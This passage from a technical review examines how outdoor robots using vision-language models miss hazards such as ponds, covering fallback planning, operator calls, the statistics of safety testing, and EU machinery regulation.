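Overlap in failures also seems to grow in bad conditions. For the 14 models in *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), average overlap rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.42 on heavily corrupted text and images. Chance explains some of this rise, because models that fail more often also fail together more often. Two unrelated models that each fail on half the questions would have an overlap of 0.33. Even so, a second VLM would help least in conditions such as fog, when the first is most likely to fail.

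Zhang (2026) offers one possible reason in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. Zhang blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the answers of six VLMs changed. The answers barely changed on 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and benchmark. Blurring tended to have little effect on the same images across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. In six published examples, three models all gave a wrong answer with over 99% confidence.

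In a sample of these cases, the output of the VLMs' image encoders still contained information about the blur, and a simple classifier could detect it 72% to 79% of the time. But the VLM's top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

Medical studies also found that different models share errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) describes a hip X-ray on which all seven systems missed the same second fracture. In *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), segmenters built on image encoders from the same release made more of their errors in the same places. A designer who wants a second VLM should therefore choose one from a different developer and test both on the same hazards. None of these studies used trail images, so it is not known how often two VLMs would make the same errors on ponds.

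### Preparing a fallback in advance

Once an alarm sounds, the robot needs somewhere safe to go, and it may not have several seconds to wait for a VLM's suggestion. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, built FORTRESS, which does the slow work beforehand:

1. During normal operation, a VLM marks possible refuges in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs for a drone. The software stores their positions.
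2. A large model lists general dangers for the site, such as "worker injury" or "chemical spill".
3. A text model turns each danger into a vector, along with many descriptions of safe scenes. For each danger, the software sets a distance threshold so that nearly all the safe descriptions lie farther away than this.
4. After an alarm, an object detector names what is near the possible routes. The planner avoids any place whose description falls within the threshold of a danger, and heads for a stored refuge. If it finds no safe route, it tries another refuge.

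On a drone, finding refuges took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds. After the alarm, checking for dangers took 0.01 seconds and planning took 1.3 seconds. A ground robot moving at 1 m/s would travel about 1.3 m during the check and planning.

The researchers tested the danger check with a legged robot in a room under construction. The system accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder. The table compares three text models with two reasoning models that received the same descriptions and a direct question about safety:

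| Method | Unsafe descriptions flagged | Safe descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 51% | 82% |
| Asking o3-mini | 95% | 80% |
| Asking o4-mini | 100% | 70% |

Ganai and colleagues rank FORTRESS with Qwen2 first because it has the best average of the two columns. The first column matters more for a robot that must avoid hazards, and both reasoning models did better on it, although they took about 3 seconds per answer. Voyage AI's text model did best on descriptions for boats and OpenAI's did best on those for road vehicles, so a developer at a new site would not know which to choose.

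Because the software sets its thresholds using only safe descriptions, calibration limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed dangers.

In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe landing plans more than 90% of the time. In a demonstration with five model buildings, a real drone avoided a fire, a construction area and parked vehicles, and landed on a roof garden. FORTRESS depends on a separate monitor to raise the alarm and a detector to name objects correctly. If neither registers a hazard such as a pond, the robot never uses its fallback plan.

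### When stopping is unsafe

A drone can't switch off in mid-air, but stopping can also be dangerous on the ground. A robot can stand still on a slope only if the friction coefficient is greater than the tangent of the slope angle. A 20° slope requires at least 0.36. Wet grass or mud may not provide that much, and the robot would then slide downhill, perhaps into a lake like the one below the slippery slope at Seealpsee.

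In the proof by Kulkarni and colleagues, stopping always works as a backup because their model assumes that the robot follows commands exactly and that obstacles don't move. Neither assumption holds for a robot that stops in front of a moving tractor. A heavy robot may also sink if it waits on soft ground, and a robot that detects thin ice only after walking onto it needs to get off.

It is often better for the robot to retreat along its own track, since that ground has just held its weight. This can still fail if the first crossing cracked the ice. Designers should therefore choose the fallback before the robot enters risky ground, and keep the robot out if no fallback would work there.

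### Calling a person

Sahu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *AnyTraverse*, have the software call an operator when it meets something unfamiliar. The operator first lists terrain types with weights from −1 (impassable) to 1 (easy to cross), and a segmenter scores how well each type matches every pixel. There are two triggers for a call:

- **A new scene.** The image's vector has a cosine similarity below a threshold, such as 0.925, both to a reference image and to every scene from earlier calls.
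- **An unknown object.** The software subtracts each pixel's best match from 1 and averages the results over the area just ahead of the robot. It calls the operator if this average uncertainty is above a set limit.

The operator can then add a terrain type or change a weight. With the scene threshold at 0.925, the system needed help on about 15% of frames in new places and under 5% once the surroundings were familiar. Even 5% could be a heavy load for the operator, since at one frame per second it would mean 180 requests an hour if each frame needed a separate answer.

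The terrain maps were good on average, with an mIoU of 0.815 on RELLIS-3D, 0.834 on RUGD and 0.852 on a forest dataset. A network fine-tuned for off-road terrain scored 0.866 on RELLIS-3D and 0.845 on RUGD. The maps aren't yet connected to a navigation system, so the tests don't show whether calls would come early enough to prevent an accident.

The second trigger has a serious gap. In this invented example, the rest of the area ahead is grass with a match of 0.9, and the limit is 0.2:

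| What else lies ahead | Share of the area | Best match | Average uncertainty | Call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | 20% | 0.2 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Smaller unknown object | 5% | 0.2 | 0.135 | No |
| Pond that matches "grass" | 20% | 0.9 | 0.10 | No |
| Pond that matches "grass" | 100% | 0.9 | 0.10 | No |

The pond never triggers this call, whatever its size, because the software measures only whether some label fits, not whether the label is right. The new-scene trigger might catch a large pond but would probably miss a small one on a familiar path.

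Adding "water" to the list helps only if it gets the highest score. If a pond scores 0.9 for "grass" and 0.8 for "water", with weights of 1 and −1, the software keeps the stronger "grass" score and marks the pond as easy to cross. A safer trigger would also call the operator whenever an impassable type scores nearly as high as the top one.

### What gets past every layer

A robot could combine a geometric check, a second VLM and operator calls. A fallback plan is not in this table because it helps only after another layer has raised the alarm:

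| Failure | Geometric check | Second VLM | Operator call |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM misses a large rock | Catches it | May catch it | Only if no label fits |
| VLM misses a thin wire | Often fails | May catch it | Unlikely, as it covers few pixels |
| Flat object that fits no label | Fails | May catch it | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Pond confidently labelled "grass" | Fails | May share the error | Unlikely |
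| Soft ground that looks firm | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The pond is such a difficult case partly because calm water can make both sensors fail, by reflecting laser pulses away from the lidar and reflecting the sky or trees into the camera. Multiplying the two failure rates would therefore underestimate how often both sensors fail at once.

The robot needs other kinds of information to catch the last two failures. Someone who knows the site can mark the pond on a map, and the software can keep the robot out of that area whatever the VLM labels it. This works for permanent ponds, but the map would not show a path that flooded overnight. The robot can detect soft ground by measuring slip or sinking, but only after stepping onto it.

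## How much testing a safety claim needs

If every layer of checks can miss a pond, designers need to know how often they all will. Most of the field trials described so far consist of a few dozen runs, while a robot that works outdoors every day may approach thousands of hazards a year. A small trial can show that a system works at all, or that it is clearly unsafe, but it can't show that dangerous errors are rare.

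### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot approaches n hazards and avoids them all. If it has a failure rate of p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%. If failures do occur, the test has to be longer:

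| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

How strong a safety claim needs to be depends on how serious the harm would be and how often the robot encounters the hazard. A robot that approaches 20 hazards a day and fails once in 10,000 approaches would have an accident about every 500 days. A company with 100 such robots would have one about every five days. That rate may be tolerable if the hazard is deep mud, but not if it is a person lying on the trail.

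At five minutes per approach, 30,000 trials would take 2,500 hours. A company with a fleet of robots could manage that, but few research groups could.

### What the published trials support

The next table gives exact 95% intervals for some results from earlier sections. These intervals leave 2.5% on each side, so when a test had no failures, the upper limit is slightly higher than the rule of three gives.

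| Trial | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, unsafe tasks in simulation | 2 of 30 | 0.8% to 22% |
| CORE, unsafe tasks on a real robot | 2 of 15 | 1.7% to 40% |
| ROAM, mannequin, fixed posture | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| ROAM, mannequin, random postures | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Humanoid with a clearance barrier, fixed obstacle | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |

Ravichandran and colleagues treat CORE's simulated result as empirical support for their guarantee that 90% of trajectories stay safe. But the interval includes failure rates more than twice the 10% that the guarantee allows. With two failures, they would have needed 61 runs to support the guarantee.

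Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume independent trials. CORE's 30 unsafe runs consist of six tasks, each repeated five times from random starting positions. Repeats of a task share the same hazard and surroundings, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per task, and ρ is the correlation between the results of repeats. For 30 runs in groups of five:

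| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | Upper bound if none had failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 15 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Six tasks are too few to estimate ρ well. It is probably below 1, since the VLM missed a wet-floor sign in only one of five runs.

More repeats would measure such occasional misses more precisely, but testers need to try different hazards to estimate how many the VLM can never recognise. If they chose 59 hazards at random and the VLM recognised each at least once, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of hazards are ones it can never recognise. Developers could base the reserve for worst cases in a certificate like CORE's on such a test.

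The choice of hazards also limits what the result covers. Success in CORE's cone and forklift tasks is weak evidence that a robot can handle ponds, however many times the researchers repeat those tasks.

Miki and colleagues ran each of ROAM's hikes once and based their sample sizes on the available field time and labelled data, not on a statistical calculation. Operators stepped in five times over about 12.5 km. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for their rate is one per 1.1 km to one per 7.7 km. Both assumptions are doubtful. A second walk down the same trail would probably produce the same error at the same fence, so testing on a new trail would be more informative.

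### Why autonomy rates and mean IoU don't measure danger

ROAM's autonomy rate of 96.7% at Zermatt is a share of time, so it depends on how long each rescue takes. A robot that walks for an hour would have the same rate if its operator spent two minutes guiding it around a locked gate, or if it headed for a lake ten times and its operator took 12 seconds to turn it away each time.

Counting interventions would distinguish these two robots, but it doesn't account for how many hazards each one met. Five interventions are a poor result if the robot met ten hazards and a much better one if it met 1,000. Some errors also go unnoticed because they never lead to an intervention, such as when the map shows a pond as safe but the route happens not to cross it.

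Mean IoU has a different problem, because it counts pixels or map cells and not hazards. Suppose a test includes ten ponds, each covering 100 cells, and a detector misses 100 of the 1,000 cells without raising any false alarms. Its IoU for water is 90% in all three of these cases:

| Missed cells | Ponds the robot could enter |
|---|---|
| One whole pond | 1 of 10 |
| Ten cells on the far side of every pond | 0 of 10 |
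| Ten cells on the near side of every pond | 10 of 10, unless a safety margin covers them |

### A more useful test

A better unit is the hazard encounter, in which the robot is heading for a hazard and must react to avoid it. One pond counts as one encounter, whether the camera records three frames of it or 300. CORE already does this in its unsafe tasks, placing each goal so that the planner would lead the robot into a hazard.

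The robot passes only if the hazard is on the map, in the right place, before the robot reaches its stopping distance:

d = vt + v² / 2a + e

Here v is the speed, t is the time between the hazard's appearance on the map and the start of braking, a is the deceleration the ground allows, and e is the possible error in the hazard's position. With invented values of v = 1.5 m/s, t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² (on wet grass) and e = 0.3 m, the stopping distance is 1.6 m. On a 10% downhill slope, it is about 2.1 m.

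A pond that first appears on the map when the robot is 1.2 m away counts as a false-safe error, even though the same detection could count as a success in a test on still images. Two of CORE's simulated runs failed because the right rule came too late.

Testers should report the false-safe rate separately for each class of hazard and each condition. If a robot avoids all of 2,900 rocks but enters 10 of 100 ponds, its overall failure rate is 0.33%, while its rate on ponds is 10%. Separate rates need many more trials. With five classes and four conditions, such as daylight, dusk, rain and snow, 300 encounters without a failure in each combination would total 6,000. Reporting results by distance doesn't require more encounters, because a single approach shows when the hazard appeared on the map and therefore whether a faster robot could also have stopped.

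Waiting for rare hazards to turn up would take too long. If a trail has one pond every 5 km, the robot would have to walk 1,500 km to meet 300. Testers can instead take it directly to ponds they already know about, including ones that look like grass or mud. They can then weight each class by how often it occurs in normal use to estimate the overall rate. For example, if ponds make up 2% of hazards and the robot misses 10% of them, and it misses 0.5% of everything else, the overall rate is:

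0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69%

To avoid losing a robot in these tests, a person can drive it towards the water and stop short while the perception software runs as usual. This measures whether the software added the hazard to the map in time, but not whether the robot would have stopped by itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recommends simulation for finding failures before deployment. But simulated water may lack the reflections that make real ponds hard to recognise, so simulated successes shouldn't count towards the 30,000.

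A new model or prompt needs a new test, and developers can run much of it on recorded approaches. But reusing the same test set too often makes its results unreliable. Suppose developers try 20 prompts on the same 300 encounters, and every prompt has a true miss rate of 1%. Each prompt has about a 5% chance of missing nothing in the test. If the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one prompt missed nothing. Developers should therefore tune prompts on one set of sites and keep another set for the final test.

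### What safety standards cover

A VLM can label a pond "grass" even when every part of the robot works as designed. Traditional safety engineering deals largely with parts that break, such as a sensor or a brake. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately without anything breaking. Developers who follow it look for unknown dangerous situations as well as testing the ones they know about. The standard doesn't cover farm or building-site robots, but its approach suits them.

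Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 grade a safety function partly by how rarely it fails dangerously. Performance level d in ISO 13849-1, for example, corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To support a claim to this level by testing alone, a developer would need three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation by one robot.

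For hardware, engineers can calculate such figures from the known failure rates of components. No comparable data exist for how often a VLM mistakes water for grass. Two other standards cover autonomous outdoor machines, ISO 18497 for agriculture and ISO 17757 for earth-moving and mining.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many outdoor robots, but not agricultural tractors covered by separate EU rules. Its safety requirements define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so failing to detect a person lying in tall grass is a legal problem. A pond that would ruin only the robot is mainly a commercial concern.

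An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Some machines need both, depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The regulation doesn't ban VLMs from this role, but several of its requirements fit them poorly:

| What the manufacturer must do | Difficulty with a general-purpose VLM |
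|---|---|
| Set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment | Nobody can list everything the VLM will and won't recognise |
| Prevent the machine from changing its settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous | CORE's VLM writes new safety rules while the robot is moving |
| Make sure that a lost network connection doesn't create a hazard | ROAM's VLM ran on a remote server during the hikes |
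| Identify the software the machine needs to operate safely | The provider of a remote model can change or withdraw it |

It is debatable whether CORE's rules count as changes the regulation forbids. A manufacturer could argue that the fixed rule is "follow the VLM's output", but then the risk assessment would have to cover every output the VLM might give.

Manufacturers must also, where relevant, give autonomous machines a supervisory function that alerts a remote person to dangerous situations. This function would probably not send an alert if the robot mistook a pond for grass, and AnyTraverse's calls to an operator have the same limitation.

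The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Union justifies this on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. A remote VLM shares all these characteristics. But the requirement doesn't apply to software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out certain automated functions.

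The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a VLM with fixed weights. The model doesn't learn while the robot is working, but it does much more than carry out a few programmed functions. Systems that update a danger library or their terrain ratings after contact, as DFM2 and VLM-GroNav do, seem more likely to qualify.

The EU will move the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. The exact content of these requirements depends on a legal act that the European Commission has yet to adopt.

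### Giving the safety function to another component

A manufacturer can avoid many of these difficulties by not relying on the VLM for safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, determines whether an AI system has a safety function by what its provider intends it to do. A system intended only to optimise performance doesn't have one. A VLM that chooses the smoother of two safe paths could fall into this category. But if the VLM is the only thing keeping the robot away from people, the manufacturer's risk assessment would still have to address the risk to them, even if the VLM is called a route optimiser.

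In principle, a second component also reduces the testing needed. If the VLM misses 1% of hazards and a geometric check catches 99% of those misses, only 1 hazard in 10,000 gets past both. The two rates can be measured separately and multiplied, but the second must be measured on hazards that the VLM missed. If each test uses 300 hazards, collecting 300 misses in normal use would take about 30,000 encounters with hazards.

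Developers can shorten the testing by choosing hazards known to fool the VLM. They can also switch the VLM off and test the geometric check on each class of hazard. This should work for large rocks, but for ponds it would confirm that the check often fails too.

Water therefore needs a different kind of protection, such as a fence or a map on which a surveyor has marked the ponds. With a map, the manufacturer has to show that the survey is complete and that the robot's position estimate is accurate, rather than that a VLM recognises ponds. Both claims are much easier to test, because a person can check the survey on foot and software can log position errors continuously. But trees weakened the satellite signal on Miki and colleagues' hike around Seealpsee, and a survey goes out of date when a path floods. The operator would need a rule for each case, such as stopping the robot when its position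 becomes uncertain and inspecting the site after a storm.

With these protections in place, the safety claim doesn't depend on a VLM that is only allowed to add hazards to the map, so 300 test encounters may be enough to decide whether the VLM is useful. If the manufacturer also lets it mark tall grass as passable, safety depends on its answers again, so the manufacturer needs the larger test.
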